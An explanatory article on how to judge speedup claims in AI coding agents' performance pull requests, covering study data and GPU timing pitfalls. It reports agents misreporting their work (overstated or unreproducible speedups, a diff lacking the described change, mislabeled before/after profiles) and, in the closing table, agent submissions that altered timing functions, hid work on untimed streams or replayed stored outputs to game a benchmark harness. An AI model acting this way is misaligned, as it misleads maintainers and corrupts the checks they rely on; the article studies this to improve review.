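# Benchmark timings as evidence that an AI-written patch makes software faster

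## What a reported speedup claims

A performance patch is a code change whose stated purpose is to make software run faster or use fewer resources. AI coding agents, which use a language model to read and edit a codebase and run commands in it, now write many such patches. They submit each patch as a pull request (PR), which includes a description and a discussion thread, and the repository's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it. The description often gives a timing, such as "2× faster", and the maintainers have to judge the patch's benefit largely from that figure.

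In PR 21371 to Cal.com, an open-source scheduling application, the agent Devin rewrote `getSlots`, the function that works out which times a visitor can book. According to the PR description, the old function took about 6 seconds on hundreds of date ranges and the new one about 70 milliseconds, an 85× speedup. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Merged, Not Measured* that three minutes after Devin opened the PR, a maintainer proposed a tighter time limit for the test that came with it. A second maintainer approved the patch, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the PR was opened. Nobody in the thread reported rerunning the measurement.

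Nothing in that history suggests that the claim was false. Devin had replaced a scan over every slot boundary with a sorted lookup that stops at the first match, which should be substantially faster on large inputs. But to judge what the two figures show about Cal.com's software, a reviewer first needs to know exactly what they measure.

### Speedup, time saved and other senses of "faster"

Base is the code just before the patch, and head is the code that includes it. The workload is the program run, together with the inputs it receives, while the clock is running. The speedup is then a ratio:

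speedup = time of base ÷ time of head, on the same workload

A value above 1 means that the patched code is faster. For the Cal.com figures, the ratio is 6,000 ÷ 70, or about 86, which is consistent with Devin's 85 because both times are approximate. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on high-performance computing code, uses the same ratio but gives an incorrect program a speedup of zero, however quickly it finishes.

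The share of time saved is 1 − 1/speedup, which grows much more slowly than the speedup. A speedup of 1.25× saves 20% of the time, 2× saves 50%, 10× saves 90%, and 85× saves just under 99%. "20% faster" can mean either a speedup of 1.2×, which saves about 17% of the time, or a 20% cut in running time, which is a speedup of 1.25×. The two readings differ more at larger percentages, so "98% faster" can mean a speedup of 1.98× or, if it refers to a 98% cut in running time, 50×.

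A ratio also leaves out the times it was calculated from. A visitor to a booking page would notice a drop from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, but a drop from 86 microseconds to 1 microsecond is about the same speedup and may go unnoticed. Hoefler (2017), in slides on benchmarking parallel computers, counted 39 papers that reported speedups and found that 15 of them did not specify the performance of the base case. He recommends never reporting a ratio without the absolute values. Omitting the base case's performance matters because a speedup is relative to a baseline, meaning the version and settings used for comparison, and a slow enough baseline can make any code look fast.

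A reported speedup also depends on how much of the program was timed. A microbenchmark times one function in isolation, or one GPU kernel (a function that runs on a graphics processor), whereas an end-to-end measurement times the whole program. Devin's figures concern one function. Suppose, for illustration, that a request on the booking page spent 6 seconds in `getSlots` and 1 second on everything else. The patch would cut the request from 7 seconds to 1.07, making the whole request about 6.5× faster. If the function accounts for a fraction *p* of the total time and the patch speeds it up by a factor *s*, the whole program speeds up by 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). When *p* is small, even a large *s* barely speeds up the whole program. *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (Blackburn, Diwan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a write-up that leaves readers thinking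 total execution time improved by 10%, when the garbage collector improved by 10% and the total by 1%. *HPC-Bench* guards against this confusion by keeping the runtime of the core computation separate from the total runtime.

"Improved performance" may refer to throughput, the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, rather than to elapsed time. Throughput can fall even when each task finishes sooner. For example, a server with four processor cores can handle 40 requests a second if each request occupies one core for 100 milliseconds. A patch that spreads each request over all four cores and finishes it in 30 milliseconds gives a 3.3× speedup, but each request now uses 120 milliseconds of processor time instead of 100, so the server can complete only 33 requests a second. The patch would therefore shorten response times on an idle server but reduce the number of requests a saturated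 one could complete.

Lower resource use is also a separate claim from a shorter running time. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, list nine dimensions of performance, including memory, processor work, network traffic and energy, and point out that one change can improve some and worsen others. For example, caching cuts execution time but takes up memory, and compression saves bandwidth but adds processor work. Some of the improvements that Qi and colleagues confirmed when they re-ran agents' patches were reductions in resource use. One patch cut the number of times a chart re-rendered by a factor of 37, and another reduced memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation. Both are real gains, and either may shorten the running time, but a reader cannot convert either figure into a speedup.

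### Why a passing test leaves the benefit open

A functional test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected output. If head passes, it is correct on those inputs. Base normally passes too, because a slow function also returns the right answer, so the test cannot show which version is faster.

A test can include a time limit, as Devin's did. It built up to 2,000 date ranges and failed if the run took 2 seconds or more; the maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. If the reported times are right, either limit would catch a return of the old 6-second loop. But head could become 14 times slower than reported and still finish within a second, so neither limit would catch the loss of most of the speedup. A time limit caps head's running time and does not measure the ratio of base to head. The limit may also be too loose to be a useful cap. Qi and colleagues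 describe a patch to the build tool rsbuild whose added test allowed 100 milliseconds for a call that took the unpatched code about 41 microseconds, and the test passed on both base and head.

The benefit must therefore be measured or argued. Peng and colleagues distinguish benchmarks, which measure the effect, and profiles, which record where a running program spends its resources, from static reasoning, which infers the effect from the structure of the code. Static reasoning can be strong evidence. *Finding and fixing O(n²) performance bottlenecks* (Williams, 2025) describes several optimizations at Cal.com similar to Devin's. It starts with a loop that checks every available slot against every busy period. Going from 100 slots and 50 busy periods to 500 slots and 200 busy periods raises the number of checks from 5,000 to 100,000, so it is clear without timing the code that it will become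 a performance problem as calendars grow.

But an argument of this sort shows only how the number of steps grows with the input, not how many milliseconds the code takes, and it is easy to get wrong. The improved function that Williams prints takes a single slot and sorts the whole list of busy periods before checking it. A caller with 100 slots would sort the list 100 times, for a total of roughly slots × busy periods × log(busy periods) steps, which is more than before. Yet Williams reports that this change made the case of 100 slots and 50 busy periods about ten times faster. The production code may well differ from the printed version, or the gain may have some other source. Either way, the printed argument does not explain the speedup, so the timing is the evidence for it. Williams advises projects to benchmark critical algorithms on realistic data and to compare execution times on every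 pull request.

### From the log to the merge decision

Suppose an agent's benchmark log shows a 2× speedup, and a reviewer wants to know whether merging the patch will make the software about twice as fast. Blackburn and colleagues hold that a claim is sound when its scope matches the scope of the evaluation behind it, and that anything the claim adds must come from established knowledge. The log covers only two builds, one machine, one workload and perhaps a minute of running time. The reviewer's conclusion would cover whatever users do with the software on their own machines after the merge, so reaching it from the log requires six premises.

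1. *The timer covers all the work.* Code that uses a graphics processor often makes an asynchronous launch, a call that hands over the work and returns before the processor has finished it, so a clock that stops when the call returns has timed only the handover.
2. *The machine state is representative.* The first run on a machine may pay for compilation and for filling the caches, and if base always runs first, head gets the credit for a machine that has warmed up.
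3. *The difference exceeds measurement error.* When repeated runs of the same code differ by 10%, a single pair of runs can easily show a 5% gain from a patch that does nothing.
4. *The inputs are representative.* In one merged patch that Qi and colleagues re-ran, a new search through a map's keys was 4.8 times faster on 600 keys and 9% slower on the four keys of the PR's own test.
5. *The baseline is fair.* An agent that compiles head with optimizations on and base with them off has measured the compiler's settings.
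6. *Both versions do the same work.* Head may be fast because it skips something, as when a function returns only some of the results that base returned.

Therefore, merging the patch will make the software about twice as fast.

If any of the six premises is false, the inference fails, but the patch may still be faster, occasionally by more than reported. In Devin's test, as Qi and colleagues reproduce it in condensed form, the clock starts before the loop that builds the date ranges, so the timed interval includes some preparation unrelated to `getSlots`. If that preparation accounted for 20 milliseconds of both the 6-second and the 70-millisecond timings, the function itself would have gone from 5,980 milliseconds to 50, a speedup of nearly 120×.

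An author can also reasonably make a narrower claim. The statement that `getSlots` runs about 85 times faster on 2,000 date ranges does not need the fourth premise, because it does not cover other calendars. A reviewer who knows that some customers have 2,000 date ranges may need nothing more. Otherwise, the reviewer can find out whether any customers do.

### Random error, bias and invented numbers

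Measurements are subject to random error and bias, which call for different responses. Random error is the scatter among repeated runs of the same code under the same conditions. Averaging more runs reduces it, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the average of 4 independent runs is typically off by about 5 milliseconds and the average of 100 by about 1. Bias is a shift that every run shares, so repetition doesn't reduce it. Suppose base and head both need 100 milliseconds, but the procedure always runs base with empty caches, which adds 8 milliseconds. A hundred runs of each will show a speedup of 1.08× with small error bars, even though the patch has no effect on speed.

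Blackburn and colleagues reprint a case from earlier work by Mytkowicz and colleagues, who compared two optimization levels of the GCC compiler, -O2 and -O3. They varied only the size of the environment variables, the text settings an operating system passes to each program it starts, by adding a few bytes at a time. The 30 runs at each size agreed so closely that the error bars are barely visible on the graph, yet the measured speedup of -O3 over -O2 changed substantially from one size to the next. The settings occupy memory, so their size shifts the address at which the program's call stack begins, and the new layout interacts differently with the processor's caches. Someone who had tested a single size would have seen 30 runs in close agreement and taken the result as settled. Random error mainly affects the third of the six premises. The other five fail mostly through bias, which is why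 a log with many repetitions can still support a wrong conclusion.

Both kinds of error involve a benchmark that somebody actually ran. An agent may also state a figure that no run produced, and a reviewer can catch that by asking for the command and its raw output, or by running the command. Asking for the output does not expose a real but invalid measurement, because the agent ran the program and copied the times accurately, even though they don't support the conclusion. One of the rejected patches that Qi and colleagues re-ran added a cache to an extension for the 3D graphics program Blender. Its PR included profiles presented as before and after the change, but both came from the same branch. When Qi and colleagues ran the actual base and head on a benchmark with many simulated springs, head was 57 times slower.

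## What evidence agents attach to performance patches, and how often it holds

The profiles in the Blender PR were at least an attempt at measurement. Many performance PRs contain no measurements, and their authors support the claimed speedup with an argument about the code or a passing test, or don't support it at all.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Static reasoning can show that the patched code does less work than the original, provided that the code matches its description. Codex wrote a patch for wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. Reading a stored result does take less work than recomputing it, but Qi and colleagues found that the new code compares the decoded audio with a field that it never sets, so each render from decoded audio still recomputes the frequencies. The repository's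 owner opened the PR through Codex and merged it four minutes later without a comment.

A functional test can count operations as well as check output. In GitButler, a Git client, each branch card on the page made two calls to fetch the user's name and email. Copilot added a cache, with a test that requests the name twice from a stand-in service and checks that only one call reaches it. The test establishes that the cache works, but not that a page full of branches makes fewer calls. The maintainer closed the PR within 90 minutes because the application's query system already had caching built in.

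A benchmark measures a patch's effect directly, but only on one workload. In the Thoth repository, Copilot changed a Python module to run some heavy imports at the first INIT command instead of when the module loads, and reported that load time had dropped from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still run the imports. The figure may well be correct, but the patch had only moved the delay to a step that the benchmark did not time.

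A profile of base can show that a patch has little to gain because the code it changes accounts for little of the running time, but it can't show that head is faster. A profile would have helped in a PR to Skyrim Community Shaders, a graphics mod for the game, in which Copilot cached lookups of the renderer's data. A reviewer asked what the caching saved in practice, and Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The reviewer then asked the repository's owner whether there was any evidence that this was a "hot path", meaning code that runs often enough to matter. The PR closed four hours after it opened.

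A patch may be good even if its PR offers no evidence, but the reviewer then has to supply that evidence by reading or running the code. A remark that the program felt faster on the author's machine adds very little.

### How many performance PRs report a measurement

Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance pull requests (PRs) by agents with 1,130 from accounts that showed no sign of AI involvement, which they treated as human. All date from December 2024 to June 2026 and come from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. For each week, the sample includes every eligible agent PR and an equal number of human PRs, so changes over time affect both groups alike.

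Agents and humans reported validation about equally often, in 82.3% and 80.6% of their performance PRs, but agents relied less on benchmarks and more on static reasoning. Among PRs with validation, a benchmark was the main evidence in 46.1% of the agents' PRs and 57.2% of the humans', while static reasoning was the main evidence in 51.4% and 39.3%. Profiles accounted for about 2% in each group. When PRs without validation are included, benchmarks were the main evidence in only about 37% of the agents' performance PRs and 46% of the humans'.

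The agents' use of benchmarks rose quickly during those eighteen months. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated PRs and 49.4% of the humans'. A year later, the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%. In Peng and colleagues' regression over the whole period, the agents' odds of using a benchmark rose about 3.6-fold a year, with a wide 95% interval of 1.3 to 10, while the humans' odds stayed level.

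*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the same group's pilot study, covers PRs up to August 2025, before most of that rise. Only 45.7% of the agents' PRs reported any validation, compared with 63.6% of the humans'. A quarter of the agents' validated PRs, or about one in nine of all their PRs, included a benchmark. One PR description claimed a 7400× speedup but included no benchmark code for a reviewer to re-run.

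These studies label a PR "benchmark" if it reports one, so more benchmarks need not mean better measurement. Peng and colleagues point out that agents may have learned to imitate the form of human benchmark reports, including plausible numbers, and their data cannot separate imitation from real runs. One of their comparisons suggests that agents attach evidence less selectively than people do. People reported validation for 73.5% of refactorings, such as the removal of dead or duplicated code, and for 82.8% of changes aimed directly at a performance resource. Agents reported it at nearly the same rate for both, 83.0% and 81.7%.

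Much of the validation also lacks a performance metric, meaning a term such as "throughput" or "heap" together with a quantity or a comparison. Peng and colleagues searched the validated PRs and found a metric in 50.9% of the agents' PRs and 52.4% of the humans'. The search misses figures in screenshots and linked dashboards, so the true shares may be higher, although about one in eight of the hits checked in an audit was false. Even among PRs whose main evidence was a benchmark, they found a metric in only 79.8%. Of the PRs with any metric, 57% gave exactly one, which is too few to show a trade-off. Of 96 caching or buffering patches that reported a gain in running time, throughput or data access, 17 also reported that memory use got worse.

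*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) found measurement to be less common in a survey of 1,343 agent PRs that change Python code and aim to improve performance. Of these, 500 (37%) offered only reasoning as evidence and 269 (20%) offered none, together 57.3%. Another 347 cited a test, 221 a benchmark and 6 a profile. The size of the effect was stated in 422 PRs (31.4%). Only 227 PRs were labeled as having a benchmark or a profile, so at least 195 of those that stated a size had a different label. Some of these may still contain a measurement, because each PR received only one label and a test can include a timing.

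The benchmark share differs between the two surveys (16.5% and about 37%), partly because they define benchmarks differently. Peng and colleagues counted a unit test with before-and-after figures as a benchmark, whereas Sehgal and colleagues put tests in a separate category. Sehgal and colleagues also covered only Python and set a target number of PRs for each agent, so their sample does not reflect the mix of PRs on GitHub.

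Both groups used language models to assign the labels. Peng and colleagues took the majority vote of three models and did not audit the result, but in their pilot, a human check of cases on which two models agreed found about 10% of the evidence types wrong. Sehgal and colleagues used Claude models and had prepared a human check of 300 PRs but had not yet done it. An error rate of about 10% could shift either share by several points, but it would not change the finding that, over the whole period, most agent performance PRs did not have a benchmark as their main evidence.

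### What predicts a merge

Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' PRs that Peng and colleagues sampled and 73.3% of the humans'. Performance PRs also had the lowest merge rate of any category in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 agent PRs. Projects merged 55% of the performance PRs, compared with 71% of all PRs in the study. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) also reports more rejections for performance PRs than for other agent PRs, and gives lack of trust or difficulty verifying the gains as possible reasons.

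A merge is weak evidence that a performance patch works, because review threads show little sign that maintainers check the claims and reject the patches that fail. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance patches that six agents submitted to 582 repositories up to October 2025, and three of them confirmed and coded each patch by hand. Of the 1,105 closed PRs, projects had merged 57%, half of them within about an hour. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the rejected PRs, and 37% closed within a day without human comment. A reviewer asked for a measurement in only 13 rejected PRs, or 3%. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found a similar pattern across agent PRs of every kind. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, while 31.2% came from workflow constraints and 33.1% left no visible rationale.

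Attaching evidence made no detectable difference to whether a patch was accepted. In the data of Qi and colleagues, projects accepted 55% of patches that changed a test, 58% of those that did not, and 51% of those that included a performance test or benchmark. None of these differences is statistically significant. Reported measurements were slightly more common in rejected PRs (20%) than in merged ones (15%), but this gap comes from which agents report measurements and is no longer significant after controlling for the agent.

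The repository's history with agents predicted the outcome far better. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent PRs accepted 33% of the performance patches, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance also rose with the number of PRs the repository had already merged from the same agent, from 37% for an agent new to the repository to 70% after twenty or more merged PRs. Of the patch's own properties, the share of deleted lines was the most consistent predictor. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged patches and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference persisted within each of the three largest agents and within repositories. These are associations, so they don't show that deleting more code would get an agent's patch accepted.

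Reviewers may still respond to qualities that the coding missed. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of patches, with the outcomes hidden. Each pair had one merged and one rejected patch from the same repository and agent. The model picked the merged patch in 33 pairs, usually because that patch was easier to read, came with more limited claims or added less complexity. The model may have seen some of these public PRs in training, which weakens the result.

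The gap in merge rates between agents and people partly reflects who merges the PR. Qi and colleagues examined 1,059 agent PRs and 953 human ones from five repositories in the first half of 2025, covering all kinds of change. Once a third party had approved a PR, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans'. But third parties approved 35% of agents' PRs, compared with 53% of humans', and people frequently merged their own PRs without approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

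In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin opened a PR to delete two lines that, according to its description, duplicated tool results in the model's prompt. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, received approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes later. The deletion had the same benefit both times, so a difference in performance can't explain the different outcomes.

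### What happened when researchers re-ran the patches

Qi and colleagues re-ran one group of rejected patches and one of merged patches, while Sehgal and colleagues re-ran one group of patches, whether or not projects had merged them. Differences between the designs affect the results.

| | Qi and colleagues: rejected | Qi and colleagues: merged | Sehgal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 30 patches with a measurement in the PR text, of which 23 ran | 30 patches that change a test and suit an automated harness | First 150 Python PRs in a random order, of which 82 were usable |
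| Workload | The PR's own, or one by an agent that knew the claim (16 of 23) | Same operation at three sizes; verdict at the largest | By an agent that did not know the claim |
| Timing runs per version | 3 | 12 at each size | 10 |
| Success | At least half the claimed gain; 1.2× if the PR gave no number | At least 5% faster, statistically significant, and consistent with any claimed number | At least 5% faster, with every head run faster than every base run |
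| Result | 6 reproduced, 4 partly, 13 not | 18 delivered, 3 fell short, 9 showed no gain or regressed | 32 faster, 28 no clear change, 22 slower |

For the rejected patches, a claim counted as reproduced if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, where gain is the speedup minus 1. A claim of 2× therefore needed a measured 1.5×, and a claim of 7× needed 4×. A patch that was faster than base but missed its threshold counted as partly reproduced. The rule is lenient, but 13 of the 23 claims still failed it outright, and the median measured speedup was 1.02×.

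Six of the 13 failures ran slower than base. One of them, a patch to the query engine Opteryx, changed when a query's row limit takes effect and made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. Five showed no measurable change. One of these was a patch to softmaple that, according to its PR, split the build into chunks, but the diff contained no such change, and base and head produced identical build output. One patch crashed. The last was 1.95× faster, but its code didn't contain the reordering given in the PR as the reason for the speedup.

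The success rate of 6 out of 23 patches is very uncertain. Even if the patches were a random sample of rejected PRs with a measurement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 46%. A Claude Opus agent ran the comparison, and for 16 patches it wrote a small workload itself, which may have missed the conditions under which the patch helps. However, the agent had read the claimed numbers, so it knew what each patch was supposed to speed up.

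Of the 30 merged patches, 18 counted as successes, but only ten of the 30 PRs claimed a specific improvement. Four of those ten achieved it, three were faster but fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss. The other 20 PRs claimed no number, and 14 of them counted as successes because they were reliably at least 5% faster. Most of the successes therefore show that a patch helped, but not that it met a claimed number. Results also varied with workload size, and 14 of the 30 patches changed the program's behavior in ways the PR did not mention.

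Qi and colleagues reject comparing the success rates of merged patches (18 of 30) and rejected patches (6 of 23) to show that maintainers recognize the patches that work, because the two groups differ in patch selection, workloads, repetition of runs and criteria for success. Suppose a PR's author claims a 2× speedup and a precise measurement shows 1.6×. The claim would count as reproduced under the rule for rejected patches, but as falling short under the rule for merged patches. If the author claims no number and the measurement shows a reliable 1.1× speedup, the result would be "partly" under the rule for rejected patches and "delivered" under the rule for merged patches. Which rule is more lenient therefore depends on what the author claimed.

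Selection could also distort the results. Every rejected patch in the first group came with a reported measurement, which most agent PRs lack. The merged group excluded patches that needed a network, GPU, user interface or database, which favored small, self-contained ones. Their gains often disappear once a compiler has optimized both versions, so Qi and colleagues think 9 failures in 30 may overstate the failure rate among merged patches generally.

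Sehgal and colleagues tested every patch the same way. Their build agent, Claude Code, was given the code and the diff but not the PR's title, description or commit messages. It wrote a workload that had to execute at least 80% of the changed lines (50% in large patches). The researchers then alternated between runs of the original code, runs of the patched code and a second set of runs of the original code. The differences between the two sets of original runs showed how much the machine varied by itself. That variation stayed below 4% in the patches they kept, so random error is unlikely to explain most of the 22 slowdowns. They also used operating-system traces to check whether the code became faster for the reason the patch's author gave.

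Hiding the claim prevents the agent from tailoring the workload to it, but the agent may then miss what the patch improves. In a large patch, it may exercise a different part of the change or never make the repeated calls that a cache speeds up, so a useful patch shows no effect. The agent may also test conditions that few users have. For a patch by the agent Jules to the photo manager iPhotron, the workload kept 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, and the patched code took 10.2 seconds, compared with 0.9 before the patch. The slowdown is real, but how much it matters depends on whether users have that many unrelated files in the folder.

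Sehgal and colleagues were left with 82 of 150 patches after removing those that needed external services or a GPU or failed another check, and up to 15 came from a single repository. They call their percentages preliminary. If the patches were a random sample, 32 of 82 would be consistent with a true rate of about 29% to 50%, but patches from one repository resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Claude models classified the PRs, extracted the claims and wrote the workloads, and Claude Code was among the agents studied. Qi and colleagues also used a Claude model to re-run the rejected patches, so the two studies could share some blind spots.

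Qi and colleagues re-ran only patches from before the end of October 2025, when agents reported benchmarks less often than they do now. Neither study breaks down its re-run results by date, so it's unclear from them whether newer benchmarks are more reliable or just more common.

A breakdown by Sehgal and colleagues comes closest to testing benchmarks as evidence. Of the 14 PRs that cited a benchmark, 8 (57%) were faster when re-run, compared with 12 of the 38 (32%) that offered only reasoning. These groups are too small to settle much. If two fewer of the 14 had been faster, the first figure would have been 43%, and 5 of the 6 PRs with no evidence at all were faster. The 6 benchmark-backed PRs that were not faster could have contained a faulty measurement, or a correct one on a workload that the build agent did not reproduce.

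## Whether the timer covers all the work

A benchmark can run the right code and still report the wrong time if the clock stops before the work is finished. This is especially likely with GPU code, because the clock usually runs on the CPU while the GPU does the work.

### How a launch returns before the work is done

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU and hands over work through a stream, a queue of operations that the GPU carries out in order. To run a GPU kernel, the CPU adds the job to the stream and goes straight on to the next line of the program. According to *Asynchronous Execution*, a chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide, the call that adds the job usually returns before the job has finished and may return before it has started.

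When a call queues a GPU job and returns before the job finishes, reading a wall clock just before and just after the call measures only how long the CPU took to queue the job. If queuing takes 10 microseconds (µs) and the GPU kernel then runs for 2 milliseconds (2,000 µs), the measured time is 10 µs, and the code looks about 200 times faster than it is.

If the timer stops before the GPU finishes, the effect on the reported speedup depends on how the author timed base. Suppose base is an ordinary CPU function that takes 2 milliseconds, and head does the same job on the GPU, also in 2 milliseconds. The CPU function returns only when it has finished, so its time is right. The time for head covers only the 10 microseconds needed to launch the GPU work, so the log shows a 200× speedup for a patch that saves no time. If both versions run on the GPU and the author times both without waiting for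 the GPU to finish, the ratio compares two launch times. A patch that halves the GPU's work then appears to have no effect, while one that merges three GPU kernels into one appears about 3× faster even if the GPU is busy for as long as before.

CuPy's *Performance Best Practices*, part of the documentation for a Python library for array calculations on GPUs, shows the output of a tool that times a function on both the CPU and the GPU. One short function used about 44 µs of CPU time and 182 µs of GPU time, so an ordinary timer around the call would have missed the GPU time and made the function look about four times as fast as it was.

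Many programs wait for the GPU only by accident, which makes a missing explicit wait harder to notice. An ordinary copy from GPU memory to CPU memory does not begin until earlier GPU work has finished, as NVIDIA's *How to Implement Performance Metrics in CUDA C/C++* explains, so a clock that stops after the copy also covers the GPU kernel. If a patch deletes a debugging printout and the copy it needed, the timer no longer includes that wait, and the patched version seems to save the kernel's entire running time.

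### Why a long loop partly hides the error

Benchmarks usually repeat the call many times and divide the total time by the number of repetitions. If the timer stops without waiting for the GPU to finish, the result depends on the number of repetitions, because the launch queue has a limited size. Once the queue is full, each new launch has to wait for the GPU to finish a job, so the loop runs at the GPU's pace.

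The same GPU kernel takes 10 µs to launch and 2 milliseconds to run. If the queue holds 1,000 launches, about 1,000 jobs are still waiting when a long loop ends, and a timer that stops then leaves out about 2 seconds of work.

| Launches in the loop | Clock shows | Time per launch | Apparent speedup over the true 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ms | 10 µs | 200× |
| 1,000 | 10 ms | 10 µs | 200× |
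| 2,000 | about 2 s | 1 ms | 2× |
| 10,000 | about 18 s | 1.8 ms | 1.1× |

A reviewer would probably question a 200× speedup, but a good patch might achieve 2× or 1.1×. If rerunning the benchmark with a loop ten times as long substantially raises the time per launch, the clock is probably stopping early. Waiting once for the GPU to finish, after the loop and before reading the clock, corrects every row of the table.

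### What each way of timing includes

The usual way to wait is device synchronization, a call that blocks the CPU until the GPU has finished all the work the program has given it. A wall clock with synchronization covers the launch, the GPU's work on every stream and any data transfers in between. The program should also synchronize before starting the clock. Otherwise, work left over from earlier calls may run inside the timed interval and make the code look slower than it is.

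Synchronizing too often creates a different error because it prevents the CPU and GPU from working at the same time. Suppose a program spends 1 millisecond preparing each batch of data on the CPU while the GPU spends 2 milliseconds processing the previous batch. The program normally completes a batch every 2 milliseconds, but if the benchmark synchronizes after every batch, each one takes 3. A patch that halves the preparation time would then cut the measured time from 3 milliseconds to 2.5, a speedup of 1.2×, although the program would be no faster in normal use. Synchronizing once after many batches avoids this error.

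GPU events time work without using the CPU's clock. The program places one marker in the stream before the work and one after it, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. The CPU must still wait for the second marker before reading the result. NVIDIA gives the resolution as about 0.5 µs, which is fine enough for a GPU kernel that runs for 2 ms but is 17% of the run time of a 3 µs kernel. For very short kernels, it is better to put many runs between one pair of markers.

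Events can leave out data transfers if the author places the markers immediately around the GPU kernel. This matters most when a patch moves a calculation from the CPU to the GPU. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* gives the example of adding two matrices, where the program must transfer three numbers for every addition. For two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 four-byte numbers, the transfers total about 200 megabytes. Suppose the CPU version takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU kernel takes 0.1 milliseconds, and the connection between the processors carries 25 gigabytes a second. The kernel alone is 100× faster than the CPU version, but the transfers take 8 milliseconds, so the whole call is only about 1.2× faster.

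In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *CUDA event timer or C++11 &lt;chrono&gt; timers, which one should I use?*, a programmer whose final result had to go back to the CPU asked whether to count the overhead of that transfer. Another participant suggested timing the copies as well. The copies belong in the timing whenever the patched program has to make them. Leaving them out is correct if the data is already on the GPU and the next step also runs there.

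A profiler records when each GPU kernel starts and ends. Adding up the kernels' durations gives the GPU's busy time, which excludes launches and the idle gaps between kernels. The sum helps locate a slow kernel, but it can differ considerably from how long the program takes.

With graph replay, a program records a sequence of GPU operations once and then submits the whole sequence with a single call. This removes most of the launch overhead instead of excluding it from the measurement. Timing only the replay leaves out the recording, which is reasonable if the application replays the same graph thousands of times.

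The choice of timing method can decide which of two patches looks useful. Suppose a program launches ten GPU kernels in a row. The CPU needs 8 µs to launch each one and the GPU needs 3 µs to run it, so the GPU is idle most of the time. One patch makes each kernel twice as fast, and another merges all ten into one that runs for 30 µs. The figures below exclude the time taken by the timing calls and are based on an assumed 8 µs to submit a graph.

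| Method | Base | Each GPU kernel twice as fast | Ten merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock with synchronization | 83 µs | 81.5 µs (1.02×) | 38 µs (2.2×) |
| Sum of GPU kernel times in a profiler | 30 µs | 15 µs (2×) | 30 µs (1×) |
| Graph replay, with synchronization | 38 µs | 23 µs (1.7×) | 38 µs (1×) |

Events would give about the same times as the wall clock in the first row, because the idle gaps fall between the two markers. All these figures are correct, but the first row predicts what users will get if the application launches its GPU kernels one at a time, and the last row does if it replays a graph.

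Launch overhead had a similar effect on KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels to replace standard operations. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of the original problems ran for only microseconds on an H100 GPU, so launch overhead could make up most of the measured time and hide the difference between an optimized kernel and a naive one. The lab changed the problem sizes so that running times fell between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The time for ReLU, a simple operation, went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. An overhead of 0.01 milliseconds would be about three quarters of the first time and 0.14% of the second.

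Larger problems make it easier to compare GPU kernels, but they don't show what a user with small inputs would gain. That user also waits for the launch overhead, which a faster GPU kernel doesn't reduce. Even a correctly measured GPU kernel speedup may make little difference to the whole program. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put GPU kernels written by language models into real AI frameworks and measured an average end-to-end speedup of about 1×.

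Even when a timer covers the right interval, the compiler may have removed the work inside it. NVIDIA's best-practices guide notes that this can happen to GPU code that does not contribute to a write to the GPU's main memory. A microbenchmark that computes a value and never stores it may therefore time an almost empty function. Checking the output exposes this if the output comes from the timed run.

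### Work on another stream

A program can have good reason to use several streams at once, such as transferring the next batch of data while the GPU works on the current one. GPU events normally record time in only one of those streams.

Suppose base does 2 milliseconds of work on one stream, and head moves 1.5 milliseconds of it to a second stream. Events on the first stream time only the remaining 0.5 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of 4×. If the GPU had enough spare capacity to run both parts at once, the job takes 1.5 milliseconds and the true speedup is 1.33×. If base already kept the GPU fully occupied, the job still takes about 2 milliseconds and the patch saves nothing. Device synchronization gives the right time in both cases because it waits for all streams. Events also work if the program makes the first stream wait for the second before recording the final event.

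Scaling Intelligence Lab lists wrong synchronization points and work on an untimed stream among the common faults in KernelBench submissions. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted such faults. Their benchmark, from NVIDIA, has 235 GPU programming problems taken from AI models, and they ran a system of AI agents on all of them. The agents submitted code to a test harness that measured its speed with GPU events. The harness and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

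| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on streams that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored outputs replayed during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, including work moved to background threads | 29 | 0.7% |

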